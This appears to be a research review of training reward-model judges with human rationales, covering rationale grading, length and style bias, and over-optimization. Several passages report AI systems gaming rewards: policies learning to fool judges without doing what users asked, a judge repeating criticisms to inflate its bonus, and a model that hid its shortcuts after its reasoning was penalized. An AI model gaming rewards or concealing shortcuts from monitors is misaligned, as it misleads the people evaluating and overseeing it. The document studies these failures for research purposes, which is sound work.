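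MetaRM needs updating because the reward model's writing changes during training, and a frozen MetaRM gradually became less accurate. In a smaller experiment, updating it raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 54.9% to 55.5% for a 7B Qwen model and from 62.7% to 63.6% for an 8B Llama model. Updating it too aggressively, with twice the learning rate and two passes per step, lowered the Qwen model's average to 54.1%.

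### Results against outcome-only training

Binghai Wang and colleagues trained each model twice with the same pipeline, changing only the reward.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, multiplied reward | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiplied reward | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

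Most of the gain came on JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, so the larger model's 6.3-point improvement amounts to 22 pairs. The team emphasizes code, where that model went from 76.2% to 95.2%, and concludes that it had learned to check programs properly. But the code category has only 42 pairs, and the model improved on eight. The 14B model improved most on mathematics and knowledge, and by less than five points on code. The overall gain is large enough to take seriously, but the breakdown by subject is based on too few pairs to be reliable.

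The team then used the 30B reward models to train policies, starting from a lightly trained 30B model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, the starting model scored 41.1. The policy trained with the outcome-only reward model scored 62.0, and the policy trained with the reward model also graded on its reasons scored 69.1. On hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1 and 21.2 respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

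Zongqi Wang and colleagues report a smaller improvement. They give the 7B model's average over seven benchmarks as 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The same model trained without the bonus averaged 61.6%, so the bonus added 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The correction also affects two of their other conclusions. Giving the bonus to wrong verdicts too averaged 62.8%, which now looks like a loss of 0.6 points instead of two. They also tried training MetaRM on the pairs without human critiques, using only whether the verdict was right. They concluded that this was worse, but its average of 63.3% is practically a tie. Their 32B model does average the reported 73.0%, but they report no outcome-only result for that size on the same data, so the bonus may not explain its lead over other reward models.

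The 7B reward model with the bonus did better in policy training than the one without. Averaged over four judges, the policy trained with it won 52% of Arena-Hard comparisons and lost 39%. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to under six with two others.

The team also tested whether the critiques helped improve answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to revise a small model's answers, changing only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct with critiques from the model trained with the bonus, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-only model. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. Unlike a comparison with the annotators' comments, this test doesn't favor critiques that merely resemble human ones.

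The difference was larger for selecting programs. When each reward model picked the best of eight attempts at every HumanEval+ problem, the model with the bonus picked a correct program 86.0% of the time and the outcome-only model 75.0%. A single attempt was correct 77.1% of the time, so selecting with the outcome-only model was slightly worse than using a single attempt.

### Failures and costs

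When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. The reward no longer depended on the verdict, so nothing kept the verdict consistent with the reasons.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues had a different problem when they used recall as the similarity score. Recall can only rise as a critique gets longer, so the model learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Using the F1 score instead prevented this for a while, but late in long runs the model started repeating the same criticism, and its verdicts got worse while its bonus kept rising. The team then told GPT-5 mini to give zero to any critique that repeated a point.

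Using MetaRM's prediction as the whole reward, without checking the verdict, worked for the 7B Qwen model but lowered the 8B Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%. Because it failed so badly on one of the two models, the prediction isn't safe to use without the verdict check.

The team tried the simplest way to save on annotation, giving the bonus on half of HelpSteer3 and using the ordinary outcome reward on the other half. This did worse than giving no bonus, which was the most surprising failure. They attribute it to conflicting rewards, since the same kind of critique earns a bonus on some pairs and not on others, but they didn't test this explanation.

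Grading reasons also slows training. With the bonus, a step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7B model, and 766 instead of 655 for the 32B model. Over the 1,200 steps of the main run, that adds about 13 hours for the 7B model and 37 for the 32B model on 32 GPUs, and GPT-5 mini costs extra. These times assume that grading overlaps with writing. Otherwise, a step takes 289 seconds for the 7B model and 874 for the 32B model. The finished reward model needs neither MetaRM nor GPT-5 mini, so judging new responses takes no more compute per token than before.

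### A comparison by another group

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reran both methods on two smaller models and compared them with their own new method. They used 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
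| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Binghai Wang and colleagues' method | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Zongqi Wang and colleagues' method | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Neither of the Alibaba methods clearly beat outcome-only training. The comparison isn't quite fair to Binghai Wang and colleagues' method, which needs human reasons for every pair and so learned from only the 12,000 pairs that had them, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. It nearly matched the outcome-only model with a fifth of the pairs, which could mean that reasons reduce the amount of data needed. But the other 48,000 pairs may add little, and Li and colleagues don't report an outcome-only model trained on the same 12,000.

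That explanation doesn't apply to the bonus with MetaRM, which used all 60,000 pairs and still gained only 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other. It had a third as many human critiques as in the original experiment and a much shorter run, which may have hurt its results. Developers of a new method also have less reason to tune older ones carefully. Still, the original gain was only 1.9 points, and it may not hold for other models and data.

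The policy results are similar. Li and colleagues trained a 4B policy with each of the 12B reward models. Its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard was 19.2 with outcome-only training, 18.9 with Binghai Wang and colleagues' method, and 19.7 with the bonus. These results did not reproduce the seven-point gain from the multiplied reward.

EnGRICH did better by using human critiques to train a model that lists, for each pair, up to five specific points a good critique should cover. Another model marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's critique. With $m$ points covered, $u$ missing and $e$ wrong, the score is $2m/(2m+u+2e)$. A critique that covers three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. As with the Alibaba bonus, this score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right.

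When all eight critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict, they provide no training signal for GRPO. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points it missed or got wrong in one of the critiques and lets it try again, without revealing the label. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the old one in the group.

The checklist writer keeps learning throughout training. On pairs with human critiques, it is trained to write checklists that rank the judge's critiques as the human reasons would. On the other pairs, it is trained to write checklists that give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. Freezing the checklist writer caused the largest drop, lowering the 12B model's average from 70.3% to 66.7%, below outcome-only training. Removing the checklist score from the reward lowered the average to 68.1%, and removing the second attempts lowered it to 69.3%.

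Li and colleagues also limited the checklist score and the second attempts to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The average was then 67.4%, the same as for outcome-only training. Partial grading removed the gain but did not reproduce the harm that Zongqi Wang and colleagues had found. A developer with human reasons for only some of the data therefore needs a good way of grading the rest.

### Grading without human reasons

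Human critiques are scarce, so two groups have used language models instead. In R-Align, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every training pair, using the label and, for HelpSteer3, the annotators' comments. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and the judge's reasons capture the decisive point of the reference, and 0 otherwise. They compared training on this reward with outcome-only training on the same pairs.

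| Model and test | Outcome accuracy | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |

The reasons changed much more than the verdicts, and only the 14B model on RewardBench 2 became noticeably more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations for the tests and judged whether the models' reasons matched them, so some of the improvement in the right-hand column may come from learning to explain choices the way Gemini does.

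In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue against using reference explanations at all, because a judge's reasons can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, instead scores whether the claims are true, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so a very low score on one can't be offset by the others.

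One DeCert example asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. Response A gives the correct answer, 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two judgments picked A. One cited the wrong conversion and scored 0.94 for truth and 1 on each of the other two criteria, or 0.98 overall. The other called five minutes "factually correct" and based the choice on A's presentation. It scored 0.23, 0.5 and 1 on the same criteria, or 0.49 overall. Outcome-only training would treat these judgments as equally good, while DeCert turns them into a preference pair and trains on it with DPO.

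An 8B Qwen model trained with DeCert scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% for outcome-only training from the same data. An 8B Llama model gained about as much. The reasons the judge listed also came closer to the human reasons in HelpSteer3-Atomic, with average precision rising from 0.206 before training to 0.262 after, although training used no human reasons. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from having more training data, because outcome-only DPO can't use pairs in which both judgments are right.

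The list of important differences comes from GPT-4o mini, which recovered only 29% of the issues that people had noted in 500 test cases. DeCert therefore trains judges to cover the differences that GPT-4o mini lists as important, which only partly overlap with those that people consider important.

### Why might grading work where imitation didn't?

In 2024, NVIDIA's reward model became less accurate when it learned to write human justifications before its verdict. The most natural explanation is that imitation trains the model to reproduce the annotator's exact words, most of which have little to do with judging. Grading instead rewards the model for finding the same faults as the annotator, in any wording. It also lets the model practice on its own text, which it will have to rely on later.

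Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The 4B model that imitated 12,000 human critiques became worse than it had been without training. Grading reasons on the same pairs, with Binghai Wang and colleagues' method, produced an average score 4.5 points higher than imitation at 4B and 1.4 points higher at 12B. However, unlike the imitating models, the graded models also learned from their verdicts through reinforcement learning. In other experiments, reinforcement learning on verdicts alone has beaten imitation by far more than these margins. Rewarding verdicts alone on those 12,000 pairs would show how much of the difference came from grading the reasons, but that run is missing.

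The data had also improved. NVIDIA's model learned from about 6,800 pairs, with justifications in whatever form each annotator chose. Binghai Wang and colleagues used the larger HelpSteer3 and lists of reasons that GPT-5 had cleaned up. Their Qwen3 models were also better at reasoning before this training began. No one has trained a model to imitate the cleaned lists or graded one against the 2024 justifications, so how much the data contributed is unknown.

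A less obvious explanation is that grading the reasons lets GRPO learn from more pairs. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its eight attempts are independent, all eight will be right on 10% of pairs. But a judge tends to repeat its verdict on a given pair, so unanimous groups are much more common than that. Outcome-only training learns nothing from these groups, while a grade for the reasons still separates careful judgments from careless ones. Sun and colleagues raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that their Llama model got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% by adding pairs of correct judgments, ranked by the quality of their reasons, to its training.

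If this is the main benefit, the grade has to reflect careful judging but doesn't have to come from people. A direct test would use the same pairs and the same reward for two models, grading one against human reasons and the other against reasons a language model wrote from the label. This is the comparison developers most need, because human reasons are far more expensive, but none of these groups has made it.

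### Better judgment or better explanations?

Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward raised rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.372 on HelpSteer3-Atomic. On creative writing, which the training data did not specifically cover and where different annotators wrote the reasons, consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. Outcome-only training lowered consistency on both, so grading the reasons prevented a decline on creative writing but brought very little improvement.

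Part of the larger gain may come from learning the kind of list the grader rewards. Single-sided praise, the flaw that outcome-only training had increased most, made up only 0.05% of the reasons with the multiplied reward. The HelpSteer3 lists contain only criticisms, so praise was almost never rewarded, and training would discourage it whether or not the model read the responses more carefully. Leaving out praise would help much less on the creative-writing benchmark, where the human lists keep some of it.

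Grading a model's written reasons can also change the reasons it gives without changing its behavior. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning, after which the model discussed its shortcuts less openly and more often took them without saying so. That model was not a reward model, but a reward model could similarly learn to leave length out of its reasons while still preferring the longer response.

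Sun and colleagues tested whether the judge's reasons depend on the responses. They changed an important point in one response from each of 1,000 pairs, for instance by correcting an error, and checked whether the reasons changed accordingly. With DeCert, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and the Qwen judge in 93.4%, up from 87.2%. The judges had evidently become better at describing the responses, but Sun and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the reasons reflect how the judge decides.

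## Do reasons reduce the preference for long or polished answers?

A judge can describe two responses correctly and still choose the longer one, so better reasons don't guarantee a weaker preference for length or formatting. Several teams report shorter answers or higher benchmark scores after training with reasons. These results are encouraging, but most of them can't show whether the model has stopped favoring long answers or started favoring short ones.

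### How the bias arises and how to measure it

Preferred responses are on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 8% longer in OpenAI's summary comparisons. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained policies on both datasets with DPO, and the policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The pairs contain few answers of that length, so a policy can't learn from them that extra length eventually makes an answer worse.

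The simplest measure of the bias is the correlation between reward and length, but a positive correlation does not necessarily show bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore also compared answers with the same content in *One Bias After Another*. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they collected an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

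All five reward models they tested failed, but not all in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution no more often than chance when it was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several of the newest models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. One of these models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Its rewards correlated positively with length (0.27) on that benchmark, although it penalized length when the content was the same.

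RM-Bench tests length and formatting together. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write detailed answers with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text), then remove the formatting, and then summarize the result. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer in all three styles, which gives nine comparisons:

- In the three easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
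- In the three normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In the three hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on easy and hard comparisons. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured the gap between these scores for scalar reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The 70B model in the table had the best RewardBench score in December 2025.

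| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX with a fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX with the estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

The 70B model loses 40 points between the easy and hard comparisons. In the last row, the correction reversed the bias, so FsfairX does 20 points better when the correct answer is the plainer one. Its average did not change. An average RM-Bench score is therefore a very poor measure of style bias.

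### Shorter answers from policies trained with rationales

The largest reported effect of reasons on length comes from RDPO, which adds a term for predicting the rationale to the DPO loss. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared the average length of answers from RDPO and plain DPO in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*.

| Dataset | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | DPO policy | RDPO policy |
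|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

The dataset response lengths are in characters. The paper gives no unit for the policies' answers, but it is almost certainly characters too, since 2,021 tokens would be well over a thousand words. If so, the average answer on Orca fell from roughly 340 words to 60.

Just and colleagues' original abstract described RDPO's shorter answers as a reduction in verbosity bias, though they later narrowed their claims. That description doesn't fit Orca very well, because the preferred responses there are 20% shorter than the rejected ones, so the DPO policy did not learn to write at length from the labels. Its answers were still twice as long as the rejected responses. Either something about DPO training itself lengthened them, or the test prompts needed longer answers. RDPO did more than undo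 this increase, since its answers were less than half as long as the preferred responses.

RDPO probably taught the policy to be brief, as the printed rationales suggested. Teaching brevity would add a new style preference rather than remove a bias. Just et al. remark that answers become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness.

The UltraFeedback result is better evidence that rationales can counteract a length bias. Preferred responses in that dataset are 16% longer than rejected ones, and DPO exaggerated the difference, as it had for Park and colleagues. RDPO's answers were almost exactly as long as the preferred responses. But even here, the content of the rationales may not be the cause, since training on any ordinary text could keep the policy's writing closer to normal. A simple check would be to replace the rationale term with one for imitating the preferred response.

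The difference in length also nearly disappeared on other prompts. Just and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama 3 on the Orca pairs with DPO and with RDPO, then evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.0. The four resulting policies and the two original models all had average answer lengths between 1,627 and 1,899. If RDPO made policies concise in general, its answers should have been much shorter than DPO's here too. The fivefold difference on Orca may depend on the kind of question in that dataset or on some detail of the training.

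Some of the printed examples suggest that RDPO made answers more appropriate and not just shorter. When asked for a tweet expressing one sentiment, the DPO policy wrote tweets for every available sentiment, while the RDPO policy wrote only the one requested. When asked for an article, the RDPO policy wrote about as much as the DPO policy. A policy without a length bias should behave this way, but a few selected examples can't establish that the RDPO policy lacks one.

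Just and colleagues suggest that longer answers leave more room for hallucination (made-up facts) and offer their TriviaQA results as evidence. RDPO's advantage there was only 0.8 points after training on Orca and 1.6 points after UltraFeedback. TriviaQA tests whether a policy can produce a short factual answer, but it doesn't count false statements in long answers, where a wordy policy would be expected to do worse. The gains also don't match the reductions in length. Answers became 82% shorter on Orca and 37% shorter on UltraFeedback, but the gain was larger with UltraFeedback.

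There is also a much cheaper way to control length. Park and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer. The new term is then 1, which lowers the loss at the start of training from 0.69 to 0.31. The policy learns less from this pair because length already accounts for part of the preference. If it is 100 tokens shorter instead, the loss is 1.31 and the policy learns more.

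Adding a length term to the DPO loss kept answers much closer in length to those of the model before DPO. On HH-RLHF, it also raised win rates by close to 20% compared with DPO policies whose answers were about equally long. Just and colleagues cite this method, but they compare RDPO only with losses that have no length term, so their results don't establish whether writing thousands of rationales controls length any better than adding that term.

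### Reward models graded on their reasons

Reasons could also reduce the bias indirectly, by changing the reward model that trains the policy. Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared two policies, each trained from the same 7B model for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. One used a reward model trained with a bonus for matching human critiques, and the other used an outcome-only reward model. Language model judges preferred the first policy, which also wrote shorter answers.

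Judges of this kind tend to favor long answers, so a policy that writes shorter ones usually loses some comparisons. In one of Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty in the reward model made answers 28% shorter, and the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Longer answers therefore can't explain why the judges preferred the policy trained with the bonus model.

The outcome-only model often uses words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed", which may explain the difference in length, since a judge that favors these qualities will tend to reward longer answers. It could have learned this from HelpSteer3, where preferred responses are longer on average. But the bonus depends on matching the annotators' main arguments, so praising detail doesn't add to it unless the annotators praised detail too.

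But shorter answers don't show that the reward model was unbiased. A judge that has learned to look for faults may favor short answers because they contain fewer things to criticize. Zongqi Wang and colleagues didn't test their reward models on pairs matched for content, so either explanation could be right.

Binghai Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to detect style bias. On the chat part, their 14B model scored 72.3% with outcome-only training and 75.7% when its reward also included a grade for its reasons. The 30B model improved from 68.7% to 74.9%. Writing reasons without a grade for them evidently wasn't enough, since the outcome-only 30B model did no better than an 8B scalar model from Skywork, which scored 69.5%.

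These chat scores are averages over the easy, normal and hard comparisons. If the larger model's gain of 6.2 points came entirely from the hard ones, its accuracy on them rose by almost 19 points, which would be a large reduction in style bias. If the gain was the same at all three levels, the model became better at spotting factual errors and its style bias didn't change. The scores for each level would show where the gain came from, and computing them requires no further training.

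The chat data has two other weaknesses. It is small, with 129 prompts according to Liu and colleagues' table of statistics (their text gives 183), so the 14B model's gain of 3.4 points could be chance. The incorrect answers are also longer than the correct ones, with about 16% more tokens in both detailed styles, presumably because adding false facts takes extra words. A reward model can therefore raise its score by preferring the shorter answer, even in the normal comparisons.

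Grading the reasons also brought the share that discuss only style back to about its level before training, but the grading may have changed only what the model writes.

### Shorter answers with a new bias

Even a real reduction in length bias can make a policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Llama model with GRPO, using rewards from the Skywork model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. In some runs they subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

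| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

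Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction reduces the reward for one superficial feature, the policy shifts to another that the reward model also scores highly. In this case the other feature was confidence. Reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt, and Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". A length penalty lowers the reward for such phrases further. At the strongest setting, it subtracted 0.08 points per token, so dropping a ten-token expression of doubt raised the reward by 0.8 points.

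They also prove that benchmarks like RM-Bench can't detect this problem. A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training writes new ones that may differ from them. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark data, but a different starting policy in each. The outcomes include a clean success, the replacement of one bias with another, and an overcorrection that lowers quality. Every score computed from the benchmark is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each response.

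Researchers can check for substitution by measuring the policies' own answers with and without the correction, recording quality and every other feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), and starting from at least two different policies. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Even the checks they recommend can rule it out only for the features that researchers measure.

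The proof doesn't directly cover training on reasons, because such training doesn't correct a single feature. Reasons might be less prone to substitution, since a length penalty only discourages long answers, while a reason such as "entanglement is the wrong concept" also indicates how to improve the answer. But a rationale that praises brevity is close to a length penalty expressed in words, and the Orca rationales contain many of those.

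The published results don't settle whether substitution occurred. RDPO did slightly better than DPO on TriviaQA, whereas the length penalty lowered the score of Lamparth and colleagues' policy by 15 points. But Just and colleagues don't report their model's score before preference training, so DPO and RDPO may both have lowered its accuracy. Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured the length of their policies' answers and their win rates, but not their confidence or sycophancy. If the judges who preferred the shorter answers also liked confident ones, a policy that had only become more assertive would also have won.

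### Testing the reasons separately from the style they praise

None of these studies changes only the rationales and then measures the bias on pairs matched for content. RDPO would be a good place to start, because it is cheap to train. The preferred response should be the longer one in half of the pairs, so that the labels themselves don't favor either length. A language model would then write three texts of equal length for every pair:

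- reasons about content only, such as errors and missed instructions
- reasons about length and presentation only
- a neutral summary of both responses

One policy would train on each set of texts. Two more would train on the same pairs without added text, one with plain DPO and one with DPO plus Park and colleagues' length term.

RM-Bench can score all five models directly through DPO's implicit reward, as Liu and colleagues have done with other DPO models. If reasons about content narrow the gap between easy and hard comparisons more than neutral summaries do, the content of the reasons reduces style bias. If only the reasons about length have an effect, rationales work mainly as style instructions, and the length term would be a simpler way to get the same result.

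The same comparison is possible for reward models graded on human reasons. HelpSteer3-style lists split the reasons into single points, so researchers could delete every point about length or formatting and train a second model on the rest. They should then use both models to train policies from two starting points. The test prompts should include some that need a long answer and some that need a single sentence, because a policy that has learned only to be brief will do badly on requests for a detailed article.

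## Can a policy learn to exploit a reward model that writes reasons?

A policy in training learns to repeat whatever scores well, so it can exploit a flaw in its reward model that no benchmark covers. Its reward then keeps rising while its responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

Written reasons might make a reward model harder to exploit, because a judge that has to explain a high score may be less likely to give an undeserved one. But the policy's text can influence the judge's reasoning, so reasons might also make exploitation easier. In the most thorough experiment so far, policies learned to fool both the judges that reasoned first and the stronger model checking them, so these judges looked much harder to exploit than judges that didn't reason first.

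### A strong model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing how good the policy's responses really are at every stage of training, and asking people would take a huge number of ratings. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton got around this by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did the same with language model judges. (This is Yixin Liu, who worked on it at Meta, and not the Liu of RM-Bench or DeepSeek-GRM.)

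Their stand-in, or gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length. It gave about 164,000 responses a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to predict these scores. Some learned to give only the score. Others first imitated the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO. If the gold judge's score is $s$ and the small judge's is $\hat{s}$, the reward is

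$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

When the gold judge gave a 7, a judge earns a reward of 0.95 for giving a 5 and 0.40 for giving a 0. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly. Before that stage, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for instance because they never stopped.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. To avoid ties between responses, they set the reward to the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would give a reward of 7.4. Throughout training, both the small judge and the gold judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

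### Rising scores, with and without reasoning

Most policies trained by score-only judges eventually got a 9, the highest possible score, from the judge that trained them. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell, and all of these policies ended up with severe reward hacking. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with a 14B judge. With that judge, the researchers tried four strengths of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and none stopped the decline.

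Both scores kept rising with 4B and 8B judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had learned to win a judge's approval without doing what the user had asked. All of the roughly 100 responses they checked from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B used the same strategy.

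The gold judge's instructions already required very low marks for responses designed to get high scores. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which judged its responses on the second version of Arena-Hard. This benchmark compares responses in pairs and has different prompts. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On hard prompts it scored 39.1%. The policies based on the two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so an exploit that works on one judge won't always work on another.

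A second version of the experiment used an 8B judge that compares two responses. This takes about six times as long because the judge has to compare the responses in a group with one another instead of scoring each one once. With Arena-Hard's style correction, the resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so correcting for features such as length removes only a small part of the advantage.

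### Copying the gold judge's reasoning

Several follow-up tests changed how the judges were trained. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 fixed examples, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. It also shows what happened to the gold judge's scores when policies were trained with each of these judges.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
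|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasons, GRPO only | 85.1 | fell |
| 8B, reasons, GRPO only | 86.0 | fell |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | fell |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 86.0 | mixed |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited even the judge with the highest agreement, which had rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than one point, but the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained with one and rose for policies trained with the other.

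Longer reasoning gave better results. Short reasoning averaged 43 tokens, medium 200 and long 982. But judges that imitated longer reasoning also learned from far more of the gold judge's text, so the benefit may not come from reasoning for longer. The judge's size also mattered. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold judge's scores eventually fell, though less than with a score-only judge of the same size.

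Comparing the two 4B judges is the closest thing to a test of rationale supervision in policy training. Both wrote reasons and were about equally accurate, but only one had learned from the gold judge's reasons. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning process can be critical.

A less encouraging explanation fits just as well. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also acquire its flaws. A policy that exploits these shared flaws gets higher scores from the gold judge too. The other judges had flaws that the gold judge didn't share, so its scores fell when policies exploited them. If this is right, imitation hid the exploitation without preventing it. The policies may have improved in the first 700 steps, before the sudden rise, but only human ratings of those early responses could show this, and the researchers don't report any.

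### When the judge resembles the evaluator

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing, where answer-only judges usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. Two details help reconcile the results. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on outcomes, an approach that also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. And in both experiments, the judges that trained the better-rated policies worked the same way as the model that evaluated those policies.

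The 32B evaluator in the creative-writing experiment also had a limitation, because it saw only two stories at a time and couldn't notice an opening repeated across many of them. In one setting, when the policy trained with the answer-only judge was rated highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line, which few readers would consider a sign of good creative writing.

Raychev and colleagues also observed over-optimization directly. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the 32B evaluator fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions are comparable. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

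Their experiment is the closest thing to a scaling study of exploitation in generative reward models. Doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. These figures are rough because they come from a fit to 16 configurations, each run only once. When policies were trained with a 4B reasoning judge, the larger ones tended to peak earlier, possibly because stronger policies find the judge's weaknesses sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130.

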